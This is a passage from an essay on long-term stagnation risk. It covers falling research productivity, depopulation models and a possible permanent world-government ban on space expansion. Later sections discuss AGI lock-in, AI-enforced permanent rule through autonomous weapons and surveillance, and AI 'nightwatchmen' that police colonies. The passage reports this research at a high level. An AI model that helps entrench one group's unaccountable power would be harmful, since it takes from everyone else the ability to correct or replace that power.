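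Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. In the industries, products and firms studied, research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. One example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage that Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

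This doesn't by itself mean that growth will end, as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out. In chip-making, the extra researchers kept the doubling going for decades. A country can also add researchers without a larger population, by educating more people or moving them from other jobs into research. But the share of a population that can do research is limited, so eventually the number of researchers can keep growing only if the population does.

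### A ceiling on ideas

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if the population shrinks instead. Let A be the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people, and let L be the number of researchers. Ideas grow at the rate

g = aL / Aᵇ

where a is a constant and b measures how quickly research gets harder as knowledge builds up. If L shrinks at a rate n, there are L₀e^(−nt) researchers left after t years. The growth rate g is (dA/dt)/A, so multiplying both sides by Aᵇ gives

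Aᵇ⁻¹ × dA/dt = aL₀e^(−nt)

The left side is the rate of change of Aᵇ/b. We can add up both sides from today to time t, and replace aL₀ with g₀A₀ᵇ, where g₀ is today's growth rate and A₀ is today's stock. This gives

Aᵇ = A₀ᵇ × [1 + (bg₀/n)(1 − e^(−nt))]

As time passes, e^(−nt) goes to zero and A approaches a ceiling:

A\* = A₀(1 + bg₀/n)^(1/b)

Progress has a ceiling because the total amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to a hundred years of work at today's level.

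Jones takes b = 3 from the case studies by Bloom and colleagues. If ideas now grow by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas would level off at 1.59 times today's level (the cube root of 4). At today's growth rate, that much progress would take only 46 years. With a second set of values, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, ideas would grow by about 90 per cent in total. Even if research never got harder, so that b was zero, people would end up only 2.7 times as productive as they are now.

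Half of the 59 per cent would come in the first 49 years. Jones gives a longer half-life, 85 to 133 years, for a population that shrinks by half a per cent a year.

Putting more people into research would help less than one might expect. If the number of researchers rose tenfold tomorrow and then fell by 1 per cent a year, the stock of knowledge would never exceed about 3.1 times today's level.

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards level off while the population keeps falling towards zero. In Bostrom's classification it is a very slow extinction, and the period of stagnation is only the last part of it.

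If the population stopped shrinking, however small it had become, the stock of ideas would have no ceiling. With a constant number of researchers, the same equation gives A = A₀(1 + bg₀t)^(1/b), so the stock grows forever, though more and more slowly. Today's number of researchers would take about 230 years to double it. A hundredth as many would take about 23,000 years, which is still short by the standards Bostrom applies to setbacks.

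A small, stable population would be stuck permanently only if it forgot things as fast as it discovered them. Jones's model leaves out forgetting. If a society lost 0.1 per cent of its knowledge each year, then with today's number of researchers, its stock of ideas would level off at about 2.2 times the present amount. With a hundredth as many researchers, the stock would shrink to a little under half the present amount and stay there. Jones mentions a possible precedent from the work of the economist Michael Kremer. The people of Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, and the much smaller population of nearby Flinders Island died out. But Kremer thought that such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, and neither island had books or computers.

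### How fast could the population fall?

A population replaces itself when women average about 2.1 children. The worldwide figure is nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that humanity has probably dropped below replacement for the first time. Of the 236 countries they studied, 219 have their own downward trend, and none of these trends is levelling off. Fertility is now falling most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. The economists warn against taking 2026 as the exact year, since the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

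Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) compares a projection that the world's population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056 with the United Nations' projection of a 10.3 billion peak in the mid-2080s. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

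Most official population projections stop at 2100. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023), a draft chapter for the 2025 anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, extends them. It follows the UN's central projection to 2100 and assumes that fertility in every country then moves towards the same low rate. If that rate were 1.66 children per woman, the US figure for 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, which would be roughly four-fifths of everyone who ever lives.

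The first two columns of this table come from their projections. The third uses the time it takes annual births to fall from 20 million to 10 million. The last comes from putting the resulting rate of decline into Jones's formula, assuming b = 3 and ideas now growing by 1 per cent a year.

| Long-run children per woman | Births fall below 10 million a year | Population halves every | Further growth in ideas |
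|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2660 | 165 years | 101% |
| 1.66 | 2445 | 100 years | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2345 | 70 years | 59% |
| 1.2 | 2280 | 40 years | 40% |
| 1.0 | 2270 | 35 years | 36% |

Geruso and Spears use 10 million births a year as a rough marker for a world that might struggle to maintain a complex economy, because fewer people means fewer specialists and fewer customers to cover the fixed cost of making complicated products. They admit that the marker is arbitrary. There were about 140 million births in 2022, and the last time there were only 10 million a year was around 800 BC.

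Jones's example of a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.5, which is typical of Europe. No country is expected to shrink quite that fast in the next 25 years; the steepest declines in the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) are 0.9 per cent a year, in Moldova and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The last column is also slightly pessimistic because it assumes the decline starts today. If the number of researchers held steady for fifty years first, the 59 per cent would become 77 per cent.

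### Will birth rates recover?

Low birth rates have not recovered so far. Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries with good records where women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. In none of them has the average since risen above two. Short-term forecasts don't show much of a rebound either. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examined 44 populations that were already below 1.5 children per woman. Its central projections keep all of them there in 2038, while the UN expects nine to rise back above 1.5.

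Governments have tried to raise fertility, with little success. Singapore committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate had fallen from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025. Sweden spends twice as large a share of its income on family benefits as the United States, yet both countries had a fertility rate of 1.70 in 2019. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) explains why such policies can look more effective than they are. A bonus may persuade people to have a child sooner, which raises the number of births that year without changing how many children they have in the end.

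Culture might change without government help, so that future generations want more children. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Geruso and Spears dismiss this possibility without consideration. In *With a Whimper*, however, they allow for it. They cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of recovery.

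Data from the 27 countries are good evidence about the next few decades, but weak evidence about the next few thousand years. They cover only women born since 1950 who are now past childbearing age, and the countries have influenced one another. At 1.66 children per woman, a population of ten billion would take about 2,000 years to fall to 10,000. A new attitude to having children could arise at any time in that period, though it would need to last.

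It would also not have to arise everywhere. Some religious communities have far more children than their neighbours. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox, whose fertility has been above seven in recent decades, and accepts that such groups might eventually come to dominate. Whether a group grows depends on how many of its children stay:

children per woman × share who stay in the group > about 2.05

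A group that averages six children per woman grows if just over a third of the children stay in it, but at 2.5 per woman, more than four-fifths have to stay. Geruso and Spears doubt that either fertility or the share who stay will remain high enough. Fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and the studies they cite find that children follow their parents' example only weakly. They also ask how a community that keeps its customs by being small and close-knit could still keep them with hundreds of millions of members.

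But only one group has to manage this for the world's population to recover. Suppose a community of a million people averages three children per woman, and nine in ten of those children stay in the community. It would grow by about 1 per cent a year. If the rest of the world started at ten billion people and halved every century, the community would outnumber it after about 540 years. Total population would fall to a little under half a billion and then rise. Geruso and Spears cite a simulation by Warren with a similar timescale, in which a high-fertility minority takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

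They use that delay to argue that selection will come too late to prevent a steep decline, and they are probably right, but it would still come in time to prevent extinction. The population would fall to zero only if, for many centuries, every community on Earth stayed below replacement fertility or lost its children to communities that did. That seems unlikely, but a long period with only a few hundred million people seems plausible.

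### Population after a catastrophe

The same doubts apply to a sudden fall in population. Estimates of recovery usually assume that survivors would multiply until the world was full again. Alexandrie and Eden tested that assumption in their anthology chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), using three standard models of how people decide to have children.

In the first, social norms set family size, regardless of wages or wealth. If half the population died, each surviving family would have as many children as before, so the population would always be half of what it would otherwise have been, even if it kept growing.

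The second follows Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that natural resources limit population. Each survivor has more land, becomes richer and has more children, until the population returns to its old limit. Europe's recovery from the Black Death fits this model, since the survivors did become richer.

In the third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh children against other uses of their money and time. Survivors inherit more machines and buildings per person, so their wages rise. Higher wages make children more affordable, but also raise the cost of taking time off work to raise them. If the second effect is stronger, fertility falls and the original loss grows. In one calibration, this happens for any loss above about 13 per cent of the population, and the death of 35 per cent eventually leaves the population more than 80 per cent smaller than it would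 have been. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as proof that this is possible.

These disasters all kill people and leave their property intact. A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the factories would leave capital per worker unchanged. Wages and wealth per person would then be the same as before, so in the first and third models people would have no reason to have more children. In the Malthusian model, the population would still recover unless the war ruined farmland in the same proportion.

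The right model probably depends on how far civilisation falls. After a collapse severe enough to end industry, people would be poor farmers without modern contraception, and their numbers would depend on how much food they could grow. Malthus's model describes such societies well, and humanity would most need the population to recover after a collapse this severe. The other two models fit a milder disaster that kills billions but leaves cities, schools and contraception in place. The population might then never return to its old path, but it would have kept most of its technology.

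### Depopulation as a Great Filter

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that falling birth rates are the Great Filter, and claims to be the first to discuss what depopulation means for other civilisations. Geruso and Spears had already asked, in a footnote to their 2023 draft, whether low fertility could explain why we have not detected any.

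Dougan fitted a curve to past world fertility and extended it to 2500. The curve falls to 1.5 children per woman in 2100 and settles at about 1.35 in the 2200s. A second, extreme scenario uses a rate of 0.6.

| People left | Year, at 1.35 children per woman | Year, at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2549 | 2273 |
| 1 million | 2700 | 2327 |
| 10,000 | 3002 | 2434 |
| 1,000 | 3154 | 2488 |
| 100 | 3305 | 2541 |

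Dougan writes in the abstract that humanity will begin to test "extinction thresholds" some time after 2500. But in the main scenario, about 10 million people are still alive in 2549, and the population doesn't fall to 10,000, Dougan's threshold, until 3002. With Rodriguez's minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000, humanity would reach the threshold between about 3150 and 3300. In the extreme scenario, the population falls to 10,000 in 2434, before the date in the abstract. Dougan gives South Korea's current fertility rate as 0.6, but Aris puts it at around 0.8, after two years of increases.

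Average fertility that stays below replacement for long enough does lead to extinction. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that it will stay there for a thousand years. Dougan considers whether people might have more children again if life gets worse as the population shrinks, but sets this aside for lack of evidence. Dougan also predicts that ethical objections will lead people to reject cloning and other artificial ways of adding to the population, but offers no evidence for this.

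To explain the silence, the same thing would have to happen to almost every civilisation. Dougan gives four reasons to expect it:

1. A species that builds a civilisation is at the top of its food chain, so it needs few offspring.
2. It learns to keep its young alive, so it needs fewer still.
3. It invents contraception and abortion.
4. It becomes comfortable enough that having offspring matters less than other things.

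The first two explain why a species would have fewer offspring, but not why it would fall below replacement, since lions and whales breed slowly and still replace themselves. Only contraception and comfort could cause that, and natural selection would work against their effect, which weakens Dougan's argument. Once sex no longer leads automatically to offspring, individuals who want offspring for their own sake leave more descendants. If that wish is even slightly heritable, through genes or upbringing, it should spread. Depopulation could be the filter only if selection failed in every community on nearly every planet.

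Depopulation is also slow, which gives a civilisation time to begin spreading into space. In Dougan's main scenario, a billion people are still alive in 2300. Hanson expected small self-reproducing probes to be possible within a few centuries, and a single launch could be enough to start that spread.

Dougan recognises that machines might carry on the expansion after their makers were gone, but replies that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when nobody needs them. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, by following instructions its makers gave it before they were gone. Dougan then treats the empty sky as evidence that machines cannot become conscious. That inference works only if many civilisations have existed and built advanced machines, which is part of what the paper tries to show.

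Low fertility could still keep many civilisations small or at home, which would explain a little of the Great Filter. It probably can't explain most of the filter, because civilisations could escape low fertility far too easily.

### Could stagnation sustain itself?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a pause in progress might last longer if it changed what people valued. Bella Caledonia's review, *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), sets out the argument. A growing economy rewards critical thinking and scientific inquiry. Without growth, that reward is much weaker, and societies might come to favour other values, such as "those favouring hierarchy and conformity". MacAskill mentions one explanation for the end of the Islamic Golden Age, that an anti-scientific religious ideology spread because it helped political elites keep power. The review notes that it may be hard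 to tell whether the stagnation or the ideology came first.

MacAskill also worries about population, and considers a world in which fertility falls to 1.5 children per woman. If the population halved every 70 years, as in the table of projections above, ten billion people would become about 70 million in five centuries. Geruso and Spears describe a similar trap for birth rates, which they take from the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues. Once economies and people's expectations have adapted to small families, returning to larger ones may be hard.

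These arguments give reasons why stagnation might last for centuries, but not why it would be permanent. When the Islamic Golden Age ended, science continued in other parts of the world. If curiosity declined worldwide, no other region could help revive it, but the decline would be permanent only if it persisted through every change of religion, government and fashion for as long as people lived on Earth. The more immediate worry is that a long pause would expose humanity for longer to the dangers it already faces.

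### If machines do the research

Jones's result assumes that only people find new ideas. If artificial intelligence can do research, L in the formula should include machines, whose number need not fall when the population does.

How much AI helps depends on whether it replaces researchers or only assists them. Suppose it makes every researcher a hundred times as productive, but each project still needs a person. The limit on the stock of ideas rises from 1.59 to 6.7 times today's level, but progress still ends, because the productivity gain happens once while the number of people keeps shrinking.

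Now suppose that machines can take over more of the work as people become scarcer. Let a 1 per cent increase in machines raise the output of research by s per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in people raise it by (1 − s) per cent. If the number of machines grows at a rate k while the number of people shrinks at n, research output grows at

sk − (1 − s)n

If machines increase by 3 per cent a year and people decrease by 1 per cent, research output keeps growing as long as s is more than a quarter, and the ceiling disappears. If s is one half, research output grows by 1 per cent a year, and with b = 3 ideas eventually grow at a third of that rate. If machines can do everything, s is 1 and the size of the human population no longer affects progress.

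Geruso and Spears were unconvinced by this reply in 2023. Technology might make a large population unnecessary, they wrote, "but depopulation could win the race". They doubted that anyone should be confident that the necessary advances would come within the next 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers had dropped too far.

AI now looks much more likely to arrive before a falling population could end progress. Since writing *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill has told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of a very rapid increase in AI capabilities. The world's population will probably keep growing for at least another thirty years. Even if fertility then settled at 1.66 children per woman, there would still be more than 20 million births a year until about 2345. Human-level AI could therefore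 arrive two centuries later than the dates MacAskill takes seriously, and there would still be a large industrial society able to build and use it.

Depopulation is therefore a serious threat to long-term progress mainly if AI never becomes able to do research without people, or if people decide not to let it. People could reverse that decision, so it would halt progress permanently only if someone kept AI out of research everywhere for as long as the population was shrinking.

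## Could a world government hold humanity back permanently?

A government able to keep AI out of research everywhere could probably also stop people from leaving the solar system. In 1998 Hanson mentioned a permanent ban on colonisation only as an aside. By July 2026, in *Our Likely Future Filter*, his best guess was that a substantial part of the filter lies ahead of us and consists mainly of the risk that a stable world government will forbid expansion.

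### Four permanent outcomes

Hanson extrapolates from two trends. People around the world now talk, travel and trade with one another more, so their cultures are merging into one. Hanson thinks this shared culture changes fast and is becoming less adaptive and more focused on moral outrage. Meanwhile, governments have become larger, more centralised and more capable, and they control more of life. If both trends continue, he expects a world government that intervenes on moral grounds in many areas of life and is good at suppressing anyone who might end it. He expects the same trends in later civilisations if ours falls, and among AIs if they come to dominate society.

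According to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, a world government is unlikely in the near future, and recent political events have made it even less likely. The number of independent states has also grown, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. But Hanson's forecast has no deadline, so a few decades of nationalism are only weak evidence against it.

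Hanson sees four ways in which this history could end:

1. Free expansion: colonists largely free of Earth's control settle other stars, and the galaxy becomes varied enough for cultures to compete and evolve again.
2. Irreversible catastrophe: a disaster is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years that Hanson allows for advanced life on Earth.
3. Controlled expansion: colonists leave, but under such heavy and permanent constraints that they can never challenge Earth or develop a healthy variety of cultures.
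4. An entrenched ban: an increasingly stable world government stops anyone from leaving.

Hanson counts only free expansion as success, and he ranks the ban on expansion as the largest danger mostly by eliminating the others. An irreversible catastrophe is hard to bring about, because most disasters would only delay expansion. Controlled expansion seems "crazy hard" to achieve. It is also a weak candidate for the Great Filter, since controlled colonies could be just as visible across a galaxy as free ones.

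If these outcomes really are permanent, what matters is which one comes first, however long it takes. Suppose that each civilisation on Earth has a chance a of expanding freely and a chance b of setting up a permanent ban, and otherwise collapses and makes way for another. With enough attempts, the chance that the ban comes first is

b / (a + b)

If a is 1 per cent and b is 2 per cent, the ban comes first two times in three, although any single civilisation would almost certainly do neither. This supports Hanson, who replied to a sceptical reader that a stable restrictive government might appear only after many civilisations had risen and fallen.

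The same formula shows that bans can explain the empty sky only if they are far more likely than free expansion. To stop all but one planet in a million, a ban would have to be about a million times as likely as free expansion at each attempt. *Beware future filters* (Hanson 2010) shows that if the whole filter is at least 10²⁰ and a tenth of it, counted in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is less than 1 per cent. For bans alone to account for even this small share of the filter, they would have to be about a hundred times as likely as expansion.

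### Why would rulers keep everyone at home?

Interstellar colonists would soon be beyond the reach of any government on Earth. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so news of a rebellion there would take over four years to arrive, and a fleet would take much longer to get there. The colonies would also multiply. If the number of settled systems doubled every thousand years, there would be more than a million after 20,000 years. Hanson points out that people on Earth might then have to contest control of their own planet with the colonists' descendants, who could be "arbitrarily-strange and powerful". Rulers who wanted to avoid this would have to prevent even the first colony ship from leaving.

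People with better motives might also want to stop it. The research organisation Forethought warns that one rogue star system could harm all the others. Its inhabitants might waste resources in a race to claim more, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. They might even set off a physical disaster such as false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats some failure of this kind as statistically inevitable. If people settled a million stars in each of a billion galaxies, and each settlement had a one in a billion chance of going wrong, about a million would go wrong.

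Hanson thinks the government would need little flexibility to maintain a ban once it was in place. Governments today have to adapt because their rivals and the available technology keep changing. A world government would have no rivals on Earth, and Hanson expects technological innovation to run out eventually. After that, the government would only need to maintain its capacities and its control of the planet. Assadi (2025) similarly argues in *Will humanity choose its future?* that new technology keeps changing which practices give a society a competitive advantage, so the same practices could remain dominant indefinitely if technology stopped changing.

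But the government would have to survive until innovation ran out, and by then starships might be cheap. When a reader doubted that anyone would pay for an interstellar voyage, Hanson replied that the cost could fall a great deal over the coming millennia. If it did, smaller groups could afford to leave without permission.

The ban would cause permanent stagnation only if the government froze technology well before people had discovered nearly everything feasible. If innovation ran out because little feasible was left to discover, the result would be a flawed realisation at worst.

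### How long would the government have to last?

If a government has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. For an even chance of lasting half a billion years, h must be

h ≈ ln 2 / T = 0.693 / 500,000,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 1.4 in a billion. The usual estimate of a billion years for complex life on Earth would halve this figure. A government that moved its people into space habitats as the Sun brightened would have to last even longer.

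Past states came nowhere near permanence. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes roughly fit a constant yearly risk, so each had about a one in 220 chance of ending in any given year, which is more than three million times too high for a world government to hold humanity back permanently.

| Yearly chance of ending | Time by which half of such governments would have ended | Chance of lasting half a billion years |
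|---|---|---|
| 1 in 220 (ancient empires) | 150 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 0.7% |
| 1.4 in a billion | 500 million years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion years | 95% |

The risk might fall over time as a government disarmed its opponents and learned from its mistakes. Suppose that its yearly risk at age t is k/t, so that doubling its age halves the risk. Its chance of surviving from age 100 to age T is then (100/T)ᵏ, and it has an even chance of reaching half a billion years if k is about 0.045. Its yearly risk at age 100 would be about one in 2,200, a tenth of an ancient empire's, which seems achievable. It would be harder to keep getting safer at that rate for half a billion years, and past states show no sign of doing so. Marten Scheffer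 and colleagues found in 2023 that the risk of a pre-modern state ending rose during its first two centuries and then levelled off.

These states are an imperfect guide because neighbours conquered many of them, and a world government would have none. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to external forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. Ruling the whole world would remove only the external forces.

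A world government might also face weaker internal opposition. *Singleton*, a forum post about world governments, asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere to go. The post recommends studying isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan. Japan's rulers banned their subjects from travelling abroad in the 1630s and lifted the ban more than two centuries later, after American warships had forced the country to open its ports. A world government would face no such outside pressure, but to hold humanity back permanently it would have to last about two million times as long as the ban did.

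### One escape is enough

A ban on space colonization fails if colonists get away even once. One reader of *Our Likely Future Filter* objected that none of Hanson's four outcomes seemed able to last half a billion years. Hanson replied that free expansion could, because nobody could reverse it once colonists had filled the galaxy. This is a good answer for free expansion, but it makes a ban look less permanent, because expansion could still begin whenever the government fell.

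A succession of governments, each with its own ban, would not solve the problem. Suppose that each government lasts 10,000 years on average, and that somebody has a one in a thousand chance of launching a successful colony ship in the disorder after each one falls. Half a billion years would contain about 50,000 such gaps. The chance that nobody leaves in any of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Even a 50 per cent chance that nobody leaves would require the chance of a successful launch in each gap to be below about one in 72,000.

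Hanson's theory of "cultural drift" gives another reason to expect such gaps. A culture drifts when it keeps changing but faces too little competition to weed out harmful changes. Another reader pointed out that a world government would face no competition, so it should drift too. Hanson agreed that culture probably decays without competition, and gave the reply about many civilisations rising and falling.

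One of those civilisations could produce a lasting ban only if its government were far more competent than any today. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson doubts that a world government of the present kind would last long, because existing forms of government seem to become less competent as they grow and a world government would meet strong resistance. But a world government might instead be a "futarchy", a system Hanson has long advocated, in which people choose the goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goals were to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents, it might be very good at suppressing rivals. Meanwhile, cultural drift could shrink the population "comfortably toward extinction", which would end the government too. Another species might then have time to try again, so such a ban might only delay expansion.

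*The End of Culture* proposes preventing cultural drift by steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, adopt more competent governments and put more value on adapting successfully. The first two would be equally useful to a government that wanted to prevent expansion. Hanson recognises this and says better governance could speed us towards either free expansion or a permanent ban, depending on the values that direct it.

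An older post, *World Government*, predicts that the first attempt at a world government will end badly and that a later, better designed one will have a better chance of lasting. In October 2026 Hanson also warned that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless we find new ways to make them adapt. A permanent ban therefore requires a government very different from all those before it, and advanced AI is the most plausible way to create one.

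### Could AI make a government permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work people do, would make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. Lock-in means a state of affairs so entrenched that it lasts as long as civilisation does. They claim that AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed description of someone's values far into the future, and that institutions built from AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

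Assadi explains why AGI might stop values from changing. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because writing something down always loses some of its meaning. An AI system does not have to age, and its owners can copy it exactly. If its goals drifted, they could restore an earlier version.

A simple calculation shows how far copying could go. Suppose that a government stores its goals in eleven copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any given year. Once a year the machines compare all eleven and replace any that differ from the majority. They lose the original goals only if at least six copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about

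462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies from eleven. This is already lower than the 1.4 in a billion needed for an even chance of lasting half a billion years.

But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Forethought acknowledges in its own proposal for AI guardians that if they are all identical, one bug could affect every one of them, and if they differ, there is a greater chance that at least one is flawed. If the original program had a flaw, all eleven perfect copies would have it too. If there were a one in 100 million chance each year that such a flaw brought the government down, its chance of lasting half a billion years would be only 0.7 per cent, however many copies it kept.

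A government that preserved its goals could still lose power. 80,000 Hours describes how AI might help prevent that too. Autonomous weapons could let one person control a whole army, with no generals who could refuse an order, and surveillance could make it impossible to organise resistance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how one group might gain so much power, through a leading AI project whose systems rapidly improve themselves. The project's lead over the rest of the world would depend on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how little the project relies on outsiders. Forethought says we cannot yet rule out that the improvement will be very fast, sustained and concentrated.

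The evidence that any of this could last for millions of years is still theoretical. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky admitted that an earlier argument for societies that stay stable for billions of years, which had been criticised on Hanson's blog, was "pretty hand-wavy" and backed only by some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman gives a much fuller argument that such stability is feasible, but it does not show that anyone will choose to build such institutions or that the first attempt would work.

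### If AI can hold Earth, could it hold the colonies?

An AI that could enforce a ban on Earth for half a billion years might also be able to police colonies, which would remove much of the reason for the ban. Under Forethought's proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Any probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves as they liked.

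This would be a mild version of the controlled expansion that Hanson thought too hard to achieve. Distance would matter less because each colony would have its own enforcer. It would still be harder than keeping everyone at home, where a government has one system to watch and can use all its machines to do it. Among millions of colonies, a single faulty nightwatchman could let an uncontrolled expansion begin. But rulers who trusted AI enough to make their own power permanent would probably trust it to watch over colonies too. AI therefore makes Hanson's entrenched ban easier to maintain, but it also gives rulers less reason to impose one.

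Forethought accepts that its proposal would be a lock-in. A code too broad and too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while one too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups evade it. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that humanity might wait until it was close to technological maturity before launching any probes, so that people would know which dangers to guard against, though a distant observer could not tell a long wait from a ban.

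### Too little coordination or too much

The best-known argument for stronger global governance is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. Nuclear weapons, for example, would have been a black ball if they had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people today.

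Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom's main remedies are to make preventive policing and global governance far more effective, though he acknowledges that the same powers could help a tyranny entrench itself.

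With too little coordination, humanity could also lose control of its future even if no disaster occurs. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory.

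Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore their competitors. If nothing else could prevent that future, its probability is at least the probability that all three conditions are absent. If each condition had a 50% chance of being absent, given the absence of those listed before it, all three would be absent with a probability of one in eight.

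Hanson welcomes competition among freely expanding space colonies because it would keep their cultures healthy. But Assadi warns that colonists who cared only about copying themselves and claiming resources might gradually displace everyone else. Assadi leaves open whether this would be bad, and accepts that trying to prevent it might be hopeless or increase other risks.

The choice is therefore a matter of comparing probabilities, as *Singleton* recommends. Suppose that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is 20 per cent without a world government and 5 per cent with one. Suppose also that a permanent tyranny would be just as bad, and could arise only from a world government. If t is the chance that the government becomes one, creating it improves our prospects only if

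0.95 × (1 − t) > 0.80

which means that t must be below about 16 per cent. Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers. The author's informal reading of history is that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, so the risk of tyranny would depend heavily on how the government came to power.

A world government might also reduce the danger less than its supporters hope. A reader of *Singleton* objected that such a government would have the same internal problems as any other, and that wars between states might become civil wars. These could be just as destructive, though they would give colonists a chance to escape.

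The world could adopt much of Bostrom's remedy without creating a single ruler. If every state policed its own territory for easily made weapons and let the others inspect its work, no one body would control all the spaceports. Assadi's strong coordination among many states would work the same way. Because any state could break away, such a system would be less likely to become a permanent ban, but it would also offer less protection against a weapon that could harm everyone if even one state tolerated it.

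### A contented world that stays at home

A permanent ban on expansion might not be a bad outcome. One of Hanson's readers suggested that a civilisation that stayed at home might achieve enormous welfare, while one that spread rapidly might become less free and less humane. Hanson replied that a world government might use this reasoning to prevent expansion. The reader answered that this did not make the argument false.

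That is true, but contentment alone is no more likely to keep everyone at home under a world government than in other theories about why civilizations stay home, so if humanity never leaves, something will probably be preventing it.

The restriction could still be mild, since a government that inspected spacecraft but otherwise left people alone would interfere with very few lives. Whether its citizens could repeal the ban matters more. On Bostrom's view, a ban that ended after a million years would be only a brief delay. But if nobody could ever repeal it, every later generation would be bound by the founders' judgement, even if the founders had been wrong about what was out there or what their descendants would want.

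## Does slower progress make extinction more or less likely?

Whether slower progress makes extinction more likely depends mainly on whether the danger comes from having risky technologies or from developing new ones. A civilisation that stopped developing today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer diseases, and it might never find a way to protect itself from them, but it would also never invent anything more dangerous.

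### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as civilisation remains in a dangerous condition, such as a nuclear standoff. Transition risk comes with a particular development, such as the first superintelligent AI, regardless of how long it took to reach. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk", and "transition risk" is Ord's term.

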